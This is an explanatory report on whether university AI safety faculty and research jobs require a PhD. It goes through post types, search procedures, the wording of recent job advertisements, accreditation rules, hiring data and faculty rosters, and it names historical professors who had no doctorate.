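# Do AI safety jobs at universities require a PhD?

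## What research jobs do universities offer, and how are they filled?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, through their own faults or through misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, describes the aim as making AI trustworthy, not just more powerful. It sorts the technical work into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, monitoring and controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. It leaves out policy research, which universities often house alongside the technical work.

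Most of the people who do this research work in ordinary departments, and a center often connects them. Stanford University's *Our People*, the list for its Center for AI Safety, includes faculty from computer science, aeronautics, psychiatry and biomedical data science, as well as a professor of social ethics with courtesy titles in philosophy and law. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* describes a joint center with the US standards agency NIST, where statisticians work with specialists in computer security and language technology. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'AI safety'* lists experts including a senior researcher and an associate professor of philosophy.

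How much it matters that someone lacks a PhD depends on the job. University research jobs differ in who funds them, how long they last, whether the holder may supervise PhD students, and who controls the appointment.

### The kinds of post

A university pays a tenure-track professor's core salary from its own budget. Carnegie Mellon University (1990) describes such appointments as "intended to lead to permanent appointment", and the review that decides whether to grant permanence usually comes five to seven years in. Professors teach, run research groups and supervise doctoral students from the start. UC San Diego's *Doctoral & Master's Committees* allows even an assistant professor without tenure to chair the committee that supervises and passes a dissertation. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says a would-be professor will "definitely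 need a PhD".

A British lecturer does much the same job without the long wait for tenure. The post is normally permanent after probation, the university pays the salary, and lecturers supervise doctoral students. Oxford's nearest title is associate professor. Research associates and senior research associates, by contrast, are usually on fixed-term contracts, with salaries paid from grants. For example, ai@cam, a Cambridge University AI initiative, lists a Research Associate in AI Risk and Foresight under *People*.

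A postdoc is a temporary research job for someone who has recently finished a doctorate, so it almost always requires a PhD. A professor's grant or a fellowship pays their salary. Carnegie Mellon University caps consecutive postdoctoral appointments at three years in total, with up to one more year to complete an externally funded fellowship. Postdocs often guide students day to day, but a professor normally remains the official supervisor. The job has also become a more common route to a professorship. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, written for the Computing Research Association in North America, that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018. Someone without a PhD generally cannot take that route either.

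Grants fund most other research jobs. A professor, or another employee with the university's permission, applies to a government agency or a foundation as principal investigator (PI), the person responsible for the project. The grant's budget includes salaries. The funder pays the university, which employs the researcher, and the salary ends when the grant does unless someone has found new funding.

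Research-track faculty at Carnegie Mellon have nearly the same standing as professors but little of their job security. Under the university's policy (Carnegie Mellon University, 1987), outside money covers their whole salary and each appointment lasts one year. The department head has to show where the funding for the full term will come from, and nobody may stay an assistant research professor for more than six years. Researchers get a year's notice of any decision not to renew their appointment. They may serve as principal investigators and supervise PhD students, and they don't have to teach.

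Other universities give their research scientists less authority. At UC San Diego, a research scientist may chair a doctoral committee only with an additional appointment as a lecturer or educator, and a project scientist may not chair one. This matters to anyone who hopes to build a research group, because PhD students do much of the computing research at universities.

Staff engineers build the software, experiments and computing infrastructure that researchers use. Grants usually fund their jobs for as long as the project lasts. Staff engineers do not formally supervise doctoral students. Carnegie Mellon also has an intermediate post, the systems scientist, for people whose main contribution may be something other than original research. According to *Faculty Positions*, the School of Computer Science's advertisement for 2025–26, systems scientists can be co-principal investigators and,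 where appropriate, co-supervise research students.

Center-funded jobs vary in rank. *Our People*, the list of people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley, includes research scientists, a research engineer, several postdocs and a senior scientist whose entry mentions two master's degrees and no doctorate. Some entries are years old, so the list is a better guide to the mix of jobs than to the current staff. A center-funded job lasts as long as the center's grants and gifts allow, and the right to supervise depends on the job title. Some people at a center work for an outside organization instead of the university. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, employs the assistant to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley center's best-known professor.

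### Papers, conferences and preprints

For the research posts, the main evidence of ability is a record of published papers. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it goes through peer review, in which other researchers in the field read it and advise on whether its claims hold up and matter. Most sciences do this chiefly at journals, while much of computing publishes mainly at selective conferences. Amato and colleagues write that a prestigious conference's program committee, a panel of researchers, has to be satisfied about a paper's claims and significance, just as a good journal would.

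Speed is a large part of the reason. Computing moves fast, and journal review can take longer and leave authors fewer chances to revise and resubmit within a short time. Some subfields, though, now send papers through journal review first and have the authors present them at a conference afterwards. Amato and colleagues call a venue's standing a useful but indirect measure of quality, because prestigious conferences publish some minor papers and less prestigious ones publish some excellent work.

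A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it, usually on the server arXiv. Other researchers can read and cite it immediately, and it sometimes collects more citations than the reviewed version that follows. But Amato and colleagues warn that unreviewed preprints, combined with papers from predatory journals and sham conferences, can make a thin or even fraudulent record look impressive.

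PhD students regularly publish at these venues before they have a doctorate, so an applicant without the degree can have the same kind of publication record as other applicants. Whether the committee considers that record depends on how the search is run.

### A tenure-track search, step by step

Under UC Riverside's *Academic Recruitment Procedures* (2026), filling a professorship takes eleven steps. The dean first approves the post and its pay range. The department chair nominates a search committee, normally of three to seven people, and works with administrative staff on a plan that includes the advertisement and the minimum qualifications. The department therefore settles much of the question of whether to require a PhD before anyone applies. Riverside tells departments not to demand qualifications the job doesn't need, but its example for faculty posts is about whether to accept a PhD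 from another field, not whether to require a PhD at all. If the department will consider applicants who haven't finished their dissertations, the plan must include that too.

The advertisement then runs for at least eight weeks. Applicants for tenure-track jobs at Carnegie Mellon in 2025–26 had to send a cover letter, a CV, statements on research, teaching and broader impact, three representative papers, and the names of at least three referees.

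The university next checks basic qualifications, and a missing PhD can end an application at this stage. UCLA defines a basic qualification as one that is objective, relevant to the job and independent of how applicants compare with each other. Under that definition, a bachelor's degree in accounting can be a basic qualification, but a degree from a "highly ranked school" cannot. A doctorate easily meets the definition because an outsider can verify it without judging the quality of the research. At UC San Diego, applicants must meet the basic qualifications when they apply. UC Riverside does not let an applicant who lacks a minimum qualification go any further, however good their papers are. Under Miami University's *Hiring Procedures for Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty*, committees in Ohio also mark such applicants "Not Qualified" before choosing whom to interview.

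Screening is slightly flexible. Riverside's civil rights office reviews the pool afterward and may recommend that the committee reconsider people it rejected. This review checks whether the committee followed its own plan, so it probably does not help someone who plainly lacks a degree that the advertisement required. Looser wording in the advertisement, such as an "equivalent experience" clause, helps more. UCLA reserves the "Unqualified" flag for applicants who clearly fail to meet the requirements and forbids using it to screen out weaker candidates, which should protect an applicant with a plausible claim under such a clause, at least at this stage.

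Committees then compare the applicants who pass the check. At Riverside, the committee picks a longlist of roughly six to twelve, often by scoring each person against a set of criteria, and the department's voting faculty approve it. (Brown University requires a longlist only when a hundred or more people apply.) Riverside's sample scoring sheet includes the relevance of the applicant's "training and past research", so a committee can mark someone down for having no doctorate even if the advertisement did not require one.

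The committee then picks two to four finalists. Riverside typically collects outside reference letters at this point, and Amato and colleagues recommend about three. A new PhD can expect one from an adviser, but someone who trained elsewhere has to find established researchers who know the work well enough to vouch for it. The dean must approve the shortlist before interviews begin, and UC Santa Cruz applies the same rule to campus visits.

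Finalists meet the committee, individual professors and the dean, and give at least one research seminar, called the job talk. The faculty then vote yes or no on their chosen candidate, and the dean has to agree before anyone negotiates salary or start-up money for equipment and students. Next, the department assembles an appointment file. For a junior assistant professor, normally only the department and the dean review it; files for more senior appointments also go to a campus-wide faculty committee and the vice provost. Any of these people can count a missing doctorate against a candidate without citing a rule. If a finalist is still writing a dissertation, the advertisement may require them to finish the degree by the starting date.

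### When a center director does the hiring

A director with grant money to hire a research scientist or a postdoc goes through a shorter process, though the university still regulates it. The table compares the requirements at UC Riverside.

| | Professorship | Research post of two years or more | Shorter research post or postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum advertising period | 8 weeks | 30 days | 14 days |
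| Where the university must search | Nationally or internationally | Local or regional search may do | Local or regional search may do |
| Check of minimum qualifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil rights office approves the pool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formal approval of longlist and shortlist | Yes | No | No |
| Who approves the committee's choice | Dean, after a faculty vote | Hiring authority, who may be the PI | Hiring authority, who may be the PI |

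The dean or a delegate still approves the appointment, but the candidate does not need to persuade a whole department. A PI who has already worked with the candidate can give that experience far more weight than faculty voting on a hire would.

A candidate's grants can shorten the process further. At William & Mary, in Virginia, the computing school settles the source of the salary before it opens a search for research faculty. If a suitable candidate already has grants that cover the salary, the department may ask the dean whether to seek a waiver of the open search from the provost. People without a university post will often have trouble winning such grants, because most funders pay grants to institutions.

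Carnegie Mellon University examines candidates for its grant-funded research faculty as carefully as candidates for its regular faculty. Each appointment needs a proposal from the department head, a recommendation from the dean and approval from the president or a delegate.

The check of minimum qualifications applies in all three columns of the table, so a director who advertises for a PhD cannot then appoint someone without one. But the director often helps write the job description before the job is advertised, and can leave out the PhD requirement if the university's rules for that job title allow it.

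## Do AI safety faculty posts formally require a PhD?

AI safety faculty posts usually require a PhD. Of fourteen faculty advertisements, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, eleven require a doctorate that is finished or close to finished. The other three, all from English universities, accept an "equivalent". None of the seven North American advertisements accepts work experience in place of the degree.

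The fourteen posts came from web searches for faculty jobs that name AI safety or alignment (making an AI system's behavior match what people intend). Seven name one or the other. The rest are in AI, computer security or catastrophic risk, and a safety researcher could plausibly apply for them. Because this is a convenience sample, it is better evidence of which wordings exist than of how common each one is. It also leans heavily toward computing, though philosophy departments hire in this area too. In October 2026, PhilJobs' *All active job listings*, an index of academic philosophy jobs, included a tenure-track post in "AI Ethics or Safety" and more than ten others in AI ethics or the philosophy of AI. The index gives each job's specialism and deadline but not the degree it requires.

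### The advertisements

The University of York has advertised for an AI safety lecturer twice. *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) is a permanent post in a group that has worked on the safety of complex computer systems for nearly four decades. *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025) starts with three years as a research fellow, supported by a foundation's gift, and becomes a lectureship from 2028. The University of Warwick's *Assistant Professor* (2025) is a fixed-term research job on the safety of large language models in vehicles, ships and aircraft.

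In the United States, Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among its areas of interest, and UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) includes safety, interpretability and controllability in a long list of topics. The University of Zurich's *Assistant Professorship tenure track for Mathematics for Responsible AI* lists alignment as one of its four target areas. TU Darmstadt, in Germany, advertised a professorship in "Ethical and Safe AI".

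Some universities advertised posts in related areas. The University of Cambridge sought an assistant professor of global risk, with funding for an initial three years, for its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end humanity or civilization. The University of East Anglia sought an associate professor in cyber security and trustworthy AI. UC San Diego opened two searches in December 2025, one in AI and machine learning (UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor (tenure track)* (2025)) and one in AI and public policy (UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* (2025)).

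The University of Rochester was looking for someone in learning theory, machine learning systems or reinforcement learning. Its listing had a September 2025 deadline, but the opening may be a year older, because a nearly identical Rochester advertisement, *Tenure-track Assistant Professor of Computer Science (Artificial Intelligence)*, expired in December 2024. Both Canadian posts are chairs: the University of British Columbia's *Canada Research Chair (Tier II) in Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Assistant Professor (tenure-track)* and the University of Toronto's *Associate Professor/Professor* (2026), whose holder may also become the Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence.

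| University | Post | Wording on the degree | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of York | Lecturer in AI Safety, 2026, permanent | "PhD in AI, safety analysis or their combination, or equivalent experience" | PhD or equivalent |
| University of York | Lecturer in AI Safety, 2025, fellowship first | Same as 2026 | PhD or equivalent |
| University of East Anglia | Associate professor, trustworthy AI, permanent | "PhD (or equivalent)" | PhD or equivalent |
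| UC San Diego | AI and machine learning, tenure-track or tenured | "PhD or equivalent degree, or advancement to candidacy" | PhD nearly finished |
| UC San Diego | AI and public policy, tenure-track or tenured | Same, in a wider range of fields | PhD nearly finished |
| University of Rochester | AI, tenure-track | "must have (or be about to receive) a doctorate" | PhD nearly finished |
| Binghamton University | AI and society, tenure-track | PhD "by September 1, 2026" | PhD nearly finished |
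| UC Irvine | AI, tenure-track | Doctoral degree expected "at the time of hire" | PhD nearly finished |
| University of Cambridge | Global risk, three years' funding | "A PhD in a relevant field" | PhD required |
| University of Warwick | Safe language models, fixed-term | "PhD-qualified researcher" | PhD required |
| University of Zurich | Responsible AI, tenure-track | Applicants send "a copy of their PhD certificate" | PhD required |
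| University of Toronto | AI, senior | "must have earned a PhD degree" | PhD required |
| University of British Columbia | Human-centered AI, tenure-track | "must hold a Ph.D. as a UBC requirement" | PhD required |
| TU Darmstadt | Ethical and safe AI, tenure-track or senior | Assumes a doctorate and limits the years worked since | PhD required |

### What each wording lets a committee do

When a post requires a finished PhD, seniority doesn't seem to exempt applicants. Toronto's post is for someone with an established international reputation, and the university will consider awards and conference talks as evidence of good research, but the applicant must still have a PhD. Zurich also requires a PhD, though it invites applicants to list datasets and code among their research outputs and asks them to leave out journal impact factors.

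Darmstadt doesn't explicitly require a doctorate, but it uses the doctorate to judge applicants' career stage. For the junior version of the job, applicants should generally have no more than nine years of academic work during and after the doctorate, or no more than four years after it. They should also have earned the doctorate at another university or worked elsewhere for at least two years since. Someone without a doctorate probably couldn't meet these conditions.

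Warwick's wording is the least clear of the six on whether a PhD is required. The phrase "PhD-qualified researcher" comes from a paragraph describing the ideal candidate, and the university lists its full selection criteria in a separate document, which could be looser or stricter.

The "nearly finished" wordings are mainly for PhD students in their last year. American departments often advertise most of a year before the job starts, so requiring the degree at application would exclude many of the people they want to hire. Binghamton requires the PhD by September 1, 2026, the day the job begins, and Irvine expects it at the time of hire. Rochester's wording is "about to receive", which leaves the committee to judge whether a student is about to finish.

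Both UC San Diego advertisements require applicants to have advanced to candidacy when they apply, but neither sets a date for finishing the PhD. In North America, PhD students advance to candidacy once they have passed their qualifying exams and have mainly the dissertation left to complete. Read literally, the requirement would admit someone who advanced to candidacy, left for an AI company and never wrote the dissertation, though that person would still have to persuade the committee. The machine learning post also lists evidence of independent scholarly impact and of ability to teach and advise students as basic qualifications.

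San Diego's wording doesn't help someone who never started a PhD, though. "Equivalent degree" presumably covers doctorates with other names, such as a Doctor of Science, but it clearly doesn't cover work experience. The public policy post accepts training in economics, political science or public policy as well as computing and statistics, but it still requires a doctorate.

Unlike the other two kinds of wording, York's lets a committee interview and appoint someone who has no doctorate and isn't working toward one, if the committee considers the person's experience equivalent. York doesn't define "equivalent experience", but its other criteria suggest what would count. In 2025 the university wanted publications that spanned AI and safety analysis, "publicly evidenced" research ability, and the ability to develop research proposals. In its 2026 advertisement, it listed fewer criteria and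 asked for a teaching qualification or a willingness to complete one on the job.

Both advertisements also require knowledge of safety analysis, including methods for software, so the posts are narrower than the title "AI safety" might suggest. York's group has a background in safety engineering, works with companies such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover, and studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. An engineer without a PhD who has spent ten years writing safety cases for aircraft software and has published on machine learning looks like a plausible applicant, but a self-taught alignment researcher with several good papers on language models might be rejected for not knowing safety analysis, regardless of the degree requirement.

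East Anglia's "PhD (or equivalent)" is vaguer. "Equivalent" may mean experience, or only another degree at the same level. Even if experience counts, the option is less useful because the university also wants a strong publication record, success in winning grants and experience of supervising PhD students. People outside universities rarely supervise PhD students.

### Does anyone get hired on "equivalent experience"?

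York's advertisements show what a committee may do, but not whether one has appointed a lecturer without a doctorate. We know of no such appointment under this wording, but that is weak evidence that there have been none, because finding one would mean checking the people York appointed, and a university has little reason to announce that it used the clause.

In an advertisement for research staff, with interviews in September 2026, the University of York asks for a PhD in computer science, engineering, psychology, safety science or a related discipline, "or equivalent experience". The phrase looks like standard York wording that departments add after whatever degree they want, so the department may not have chosen it with a particular sort of applicant in mind.

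Still, an applicant can point to even standard wording, and the committee then has to judge whether the experience is equivalent. York also belongs to Disability Confident, a British scheme under which it promises to interview a fair and proportionate number of disabled applicants who meet the essential criteria. If a disabled applicant has a long record in safety engineering but no PhD, the committee can't tell whether the promise applies until it decides what "equivalent" means.

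An applicant considering this route would benefit from emailing the contact named in the advertisement before writing a full application. They could ask whether the department has shortlisted anyone based on experience before, and what that person had done.

### Where the requirement comes from

The University of British Columbia is the only one in the set that explicitly describes the rule as university-wide. Its wording, "As a UBC requirement", suggests that the department could not have dropped the PhD. The University of California appears to leave more to its campuses or departments, since San Diego and Irvine word the requirement differently. Darmstadt, in Germany, refers applicants to a state law, the Hessian Higher Education Act, for the conditions of employment.

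American universities also have to satisfy accreditors, which review whole institutions. Students can use federal financial aid only at universities that accreditors have approved. Accreditors have rules about who can teach, but these don't always require a PhD.

*Faculty Credentials* (2019) gives the position of the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC), the main accreditor in the American South. SACSCOC's standard requires a university to justify and document the qualifications of its faculty for each educational program, but doesn't mention any degree. Under its guidelines for universities that choose to define qualifications by credentials, a master's degree is enough to teach general education courses to undergraduates if the teacher has taken at least 18 semester hours of graduate courses in the subject.

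Qualifying to teach graduate students without a PhD is harder. The University of North Alabama's *SACSCOC Credentials Guidelines* call for an earned doctorate or other terminal degree (the highest degree normally awarded in a field) in the same discipline or a related one. This affects research professorships because their holders normally teach graduate students. Both San Diego posts, for example, involve undergraduate and graduate teaching.

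But a university can make exceptions. Southeastern Louisiana University's *Faculty Credentialing Guidelines* allow it to consider relevant work experience, professional licenses, honors, a documented record of excellent teaching and other achievements, if it justifies and documents the decision. Eastern Mennonite University's *Guidance on Writing Faculty Credential Justifications* requires the paperwork to show that the instructor is prepared to teach the specific course. The paperwork does not have to defend the hiring decision. A new professor without a doctorate who taught three graduate courses might therefore need three justifications.

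Some universities have read the southern rules more strictly. According to an older document from Stephen F. Austin State University, in Texas, previous teaching experience is not enough by itself. The university must also be ready to show that the instructor is the best person available for the course, given the university's location and the caliber of faculty it can attract. A well-known university in a large city would presumably find that harder to show than a small one in a remote town.

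The Higher Learning Commission, which accredits universities across much of the Midwest and beyond, gives them more discretion. Its *Adopted Policy Changes* records a November 2023 revision that made each institution responsible for a reasonable process of deciding who is qualified. Institutions could consider factors such as academic credentials, progress toward them and "equivalent experience", the same phrase that York uses. The commission has since revised the policy that contains this rule, *Assumed Practices*, most recently in November 2025. Its current guidance still requires institutions to have policies and procedures for deciding whether faculty are qualified, and still lets them consider a variety of factors. A Midwestern university could apparently use York's wording to advertise a professorship without breaking its accreditor's rules, if its own policy allowed it.

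Neither of these bodies accredits the four American universities in the table, which are in California and New York and have other accreditors. Accreditation also seems a poor explanation for the general pattern, because universities in Britain, Canada and Switzerland ask for a PhD with no American accreditor to satisfy. Warwick asks for a PhD-qualified researcher even for a job with minimal teaching. It seems more likely that departments ask for a doctorate because they regard it as the normal training for someone who will run a research group, and that accreditation gives some American departments an extra reason not to make exceptions.

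Once a university has published the requirement, it has to apply it to everyone. San Diego promises in its advertisements that all qualified applicants will receive consideration without regard to race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics. If a committee waived the degree for one brilliant applicant and rejected another for not having it, the second could reasonably ask why, and the university would need an explanation unrelated to those characteristics. People who didn't apply because of the requirement would have a grievance too. US discrimination law doesn't require universities to ask for a PhD, but it makes quiet exceptions risky after a search has opened. A department that wants to consider people without doctorates would be safer saying so in the advertisement and then holding every applicant's experience to the same standard.

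### Professorial titles that don't need a doctorate

People without a PhD can become professors in computing departments if the job is mainly teaching. *Job Postings*, an online list of posts from the 2025–26 hiring season that do not require a PhD, has ten entries. They include assistant teaching professorships at the University of Washington and Ontario Tech University, a "teaching stream" assistant professorship at the University of Toronto, and lecturer jobs at Berkeley, Arizona and the University of Texas at Austin. (An American lecturer is usually a teacher without a route to tenure, so the title means something quite different at York.) One job, at the University of Toronto Mississauga, is listed only as "Assistant Professor", without specifying whether it is in the teaching stream.

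None of the ten entries mentions AI safety. The closest is Washington's, which focuses on people who can teach advanced undergraduate and graduate AI courses and help lead the department's AI-focused graduate programs. So at least one large American university is willing to let someone without a doctorate teach AI to graduate students, which is another reason to doubt that teaching rules explain the PhD requirement for research professors. Toronto's computer science department also accepts applicants without a PhD for its teaching stream, but not for its senior research post.

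Professor of the practice is a title for people whose reputation comes from professional work outside universities, such as engineering, law or government. The list includes a University of Pennsylvania search for a lecturer and a "Practice Assistant Professor" in computer and information science. Professor of the practice may be the most natural professorial title for an experienced engineer from an AI company. It can provide a university affiliation, students and colleagues without requiring a conventional academic background.

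It is harder to tell how much research these jobs allow. *Job Postings* gives no teaching loads or research time for any of them, and neither "teaching professor" nor "professor of the practice" comes with a standard amount of research time across universities. Teaching-track faculty generally spend most of the academic year on courses, and many do research only in the summer or not at all. The Berkeley job is mostly summer teaching, which would take up that time too.

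The research professorships involve much less teaching. Zurich expects its new assistant professor to teach two to four hours a week during the semester, and provides money for staff and start-up costs. Darmstadt has halved the normal teaching load for its AI safety professor, to four hours a week. Someone teaching three or four large courses a year would struggle to produce research at the same rate, whatever their ability.

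Before accepting a post with one of these titles, anyone who wants to do safety research should ask how many courses they would teach each term, whether the university would let them apply for grants as principal investigator, and whether they could supervise PhD students. Someone who can neither apply for grants in that role nor supervise PhD students will probably have to do research as a collaborator in somebody else's group.

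## Is anyone without a PhD actually hired as AI safety faculty?

Public evidence suggests that universities very rarely hire AI safety faculty without PhDs. About 6% of professors at American universities that grant doctorates don't have one, but the share is highest in subjects such as theater and art history. Two public lists of AI safety faculty name no professor who clearly lacks a PhD, though the lists are too incomplete to rule out that some do. A few celebrated computer scientists became professors without the degree, mostly in Britain and mostly decades ago.

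### Professors without doctorates in the United States

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed tenured and tenure-track faculty from 2011 to 2020. The researchers began with yearly employment records from all 392 American universities that grant doctorates, and each professor's most advanced degree. After they cleaned the data and dropped departments with patchy records, they had 295,089 people at 368 universities.

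The original records gave a highest degree for 98.2% of the faculty. For 5.3% of those people it was a master's and for 0.4% a bachelor's, so 5.7% had no doctorate. This is a better estimate than the 7.3% implied by the paper's other figure, that 92.7% of all faculty have doctorates. Most of the difference is people with no recorded degree.

Many of these people work in a few fields. In theater, 67% of the faculty have no doctorate, compared with 44% in art history, 30% in music and 11% in English. The share is 7% across the rest of the humanities and 1% in the social sciences. In the arts, a master of fine arts is often the highest degree that departments expect, so a theater professor with a master's degree usually has the expected qualification.

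Wapman and colleagues don't give a figure for computer science in their text. They report that faculty in the humanities and the applied sciences are the least likely to have doctorates, and they group computing separately, with mathematics. The share of computing faculty without doctorates is therefore probably below average. The data they released can't settle the question by itself, because it leaves out anyone without a doctorate. According to Netzschleuder's catalog entry for the data, *Faculty hiring networks in the US (2022)* (2022), each link counts people with a doctorate from one university who work at another.

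Other counts have the same gap. For *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students*, Wills (2024) collected the names and titles of more than 16,000 American computer science faculty from department web pages. He could not collect their educational backgrounds, because many departments don't publish them. He did find that more than 800 American institutions teach computer science without offering a PhD in it. Research on doctoral universities misses these institutions, some of which may be less strict about credentials. But they are also less likely to have the doctoral students and research time that an AI safety group needs.

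Even a reliable figure for the share of computing faculty without doctorates would probably overstate a new applicant's chances, because it would include people hired decades ago. Suppose a department hires one person a year and each stays for thirty years. If two of its current faculty lack doctorates, both hired more than twenty years ago, the figure would be 7%, even though the department may no longer consider such applicants.

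Separating recent hires from older ones would help, but the definition Wapman and colleagues use for most of their analysis would miss people without PhDs who become faculty after many years in industry. It counts someone as a new hire only if they earned their degree within four years of first appearing in the records as faculty. That works well for new PhDs, but an engineer who finished a master's degree in 2006, worked at a company for ten years and became a professor in 2016 would count as existing faculty.

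Applicants with doctorates aren't on an equal footing either. Wapman and colleagues found that 80% of professors with American doctorates trained at about a fifth of the universities. In mathematics and computing, only 13% work at a university more prestigious than the one where they trained. (They rank a university highly if other highly ranked universities hire its graduates.) They caution that these patterns can't predict an individual's outcome. Still, committees seem to rely heavily on where someone trained, or on advantages that come with it, such as well-known referees. Applicants without a PhD usually have to build those connections some other way.

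### Who computing departments hired in 2025

The best recent figures on computing come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs in computing. The survey collects data on where new professors came from, but not on whether they have doctorates. The table uses figures from its chapter on faculty, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*.

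| Role | People in post, 2025 | Posts departments tried to fill | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 1,475 | 388 | 303 |
| Associate professor | 875 | 46 | 26 |
| Full professor | 1,221 | 43 | 31 |
| Teaching professor | 1,064 | 148 | 118 |
| Other instructor | 403 | 52 | 55 |
| Researcher | 195 | 31 | 36 |
| Postdoc | 323 | 106 | 122 |

Departments filled 78% of the assistant professorships they tried to fill, and a smaller share of the senior posts. They filled more research and postdoc jobs than they had planned, perhaps because a new grant can create a job partway through the year.

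Of the 98 reasons departments gave for unfilled posts across all roles, 45 were that candidates had turned down offers, and only 21 were that the department had not found anyone who met its hiring goals. A shortage of qualified people might give a department reason to reconsider the PhD requirement. But if its first choice goes elsewhere, the obvious responses are to offer more money or call the next person on the shortlist, who probably also has a PhD.

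The supply of new PhDs is growing too. The departments surveyed awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2024–25, about 16% more than the year before. That is more than four for every assistant professorship filled, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same departments and many graduates don't want to be professors. In the 89 departments that the association tracked from 2020 to 2025, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in the last year, to 1,100. The number of associate and full professors also fell. New enrollments in computer science PhD programs fell by 15% in 2025, which could ease the competition when that smaller cohort graduates, mostly around 2030 or later.

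Departments reported the previous position of 218 new assistant professors. Of these, 82 (38%) were recent postdocs, 74 (34%) came from another school and 17% were new PhDs. The postdocs and new PhDs, a little over half, almost certainly all have doctorates. Those from other schools probably do too, but the survey doesn't confirm it.

That leaves about 25 people, or 11%. They presumably came from industry, the only other source the survey reports across all roles. But the Computing Research Association also writes that people from industry mostly took jobs off the tenure track. That is hard to reconcile with 25 of the 55 industry hires becoming assistant professors, especially as another 15 became teaching professors. The 11% is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate.

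Someone hired from industry may still have a PhD. Jaime Fernández Fisac finished a PhD at Berkeley, worked as a research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo and then became an assistant professor at Princeton. A survey of previous employers would probably group him with self-taught engineers. Many people in companies' AI research groups have doctorates, and they are the industry applicants most likely to have the papers and references that a search committee wants.

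### Counting degrees on AI safety rosters

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley publishes short biographies of its faculty and affiliates, 34 of whom are listed with professorial titles. Twenty-two of those biographies mention a doctorate. The other twelve don't indicate whether the person has one.

The twelve biographies that don't list a PhD are weak evidence that those professors lack one. For example, the biography of Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at Toronto, mentions an award for her PhD work without listing the degree itself. But a professor on the list who did lack a doctorate would probably have a biography like these.

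When a sample contains no exceptions, statisticians often use the "rule of three" to estimate how common exceptions could still be. If a share *p* of AI safety professors lack a doctorate, the chance that *n* professors picked at random all have one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

For the 22 professors with a confirmed doctorate, the limit is 3/22, or about 14%. If all 34 have doctorates, it falls to 3/34, or about 9%. Even then, the list is too short to rule out that one AI safety professor in twelve has no PhD, though that share seems implausibly high given what the advertisements require.

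The rule also assumes a random sample, which this list is not. The center's professors are concentrated at Berkeley and connected to one another. They include philosophers, a sociologist and a professor of gender studies, whose departments hire by different standards and didn't necessarily hire them to work on AI safety. Many got their jobs long before AI safety was a recognized field. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the rule suggests. The rule also estimates the share of professors who lack a doctorate, not the chance that an applicant without one will get a job.

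The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has a longer list, the *AI Existential Safety Community*, which names 63 faculty members. If all 63 had doctorates, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5% on the share without one. But the list gives only names, titles and universities, so someone would have to look up each person's degrees. Six of the 63 are also among the Berkeley center's 34, so adding the two lists would count them twice.

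Professors apply to join this list, and one attraction is funding for graduate students and postdocs, which biases the list toward people who already supervise them. Not all 63 people listed are on the tenure track. They include research professors, a lecturer at an observatory and a visiting professor at a law school. Some entries are also out of date. For example, David Krueger appears as an assistant professor at Cambridge, while the Berkeley center lists him at the University of Montreal.

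Law is an exception for people interested in AI policy. American law schools have long hired professors whose highest degree is a JD, the three-year professional law degree. But a PhD is common among law professors close to this field. For example, Gillian Hadfield, an affiliate of the Berkeley center who works on legal systems and technology, has both a JD and a PhD in economics.

Five of the 22 alumni the center lists are assistant professors, at MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Oregon State and the University of Southern California. Three of them were PhD students while at the center, and the other two were postdocs who had earned doctorates elsewhere. Of the two former research engineers on the list, one went to Google and the other completed a master's degree at ETH Zurich.

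People without a doctorate can still be formally affiliated with the center. One affiliate, Brian Christian, wrote *The Alignment Problem*, and his biography lists degrees in philosophy, computer science and poetry but no doctorate. Another, Rosie Campbell, has a master's degree in computer science and used to be the center's assistant director. Neither has a professorial title.

### Computer scientists who became professors without a PhD

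Tony Hoare and Robin Milner both became professors without a PhD, and both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Hoare studied classics at Oxford, devised the sorting algorithm Quicksort as a visiting student in Moscow and then worked for a British computer manufacturer. Queen's University Belfast made him a professor in 1968, and he moved to a chair at Oxford in 1977. Milner studied at Cambridge, worked as a programmer and held several university posts before joining the University of Edinburgh in 1973. He became a professor there and later at Cambridge.

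Simon Peyton Jones is a later example. He worked in industry for about two years, then became a lecturer at University College London in the 1980s and a professor at Glasgow in 1990. He was one of the main designers of the programming language Haskell.

These careers show that people can do excellent research and run a research group without a doctorate. They are much weaker evidence about hiring today. When Belfast appointed Hoare, computing was a new subject and few people had a doctorate in it, so a department that required one would have had very few candidates.

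Universities once hired computer scientists without computing doctorates, and someone could argue that they should do the same in AI safety. The field is young, some of its ideas came from people outside universities, and few senior researchers have a PhD specifically in AI safety.

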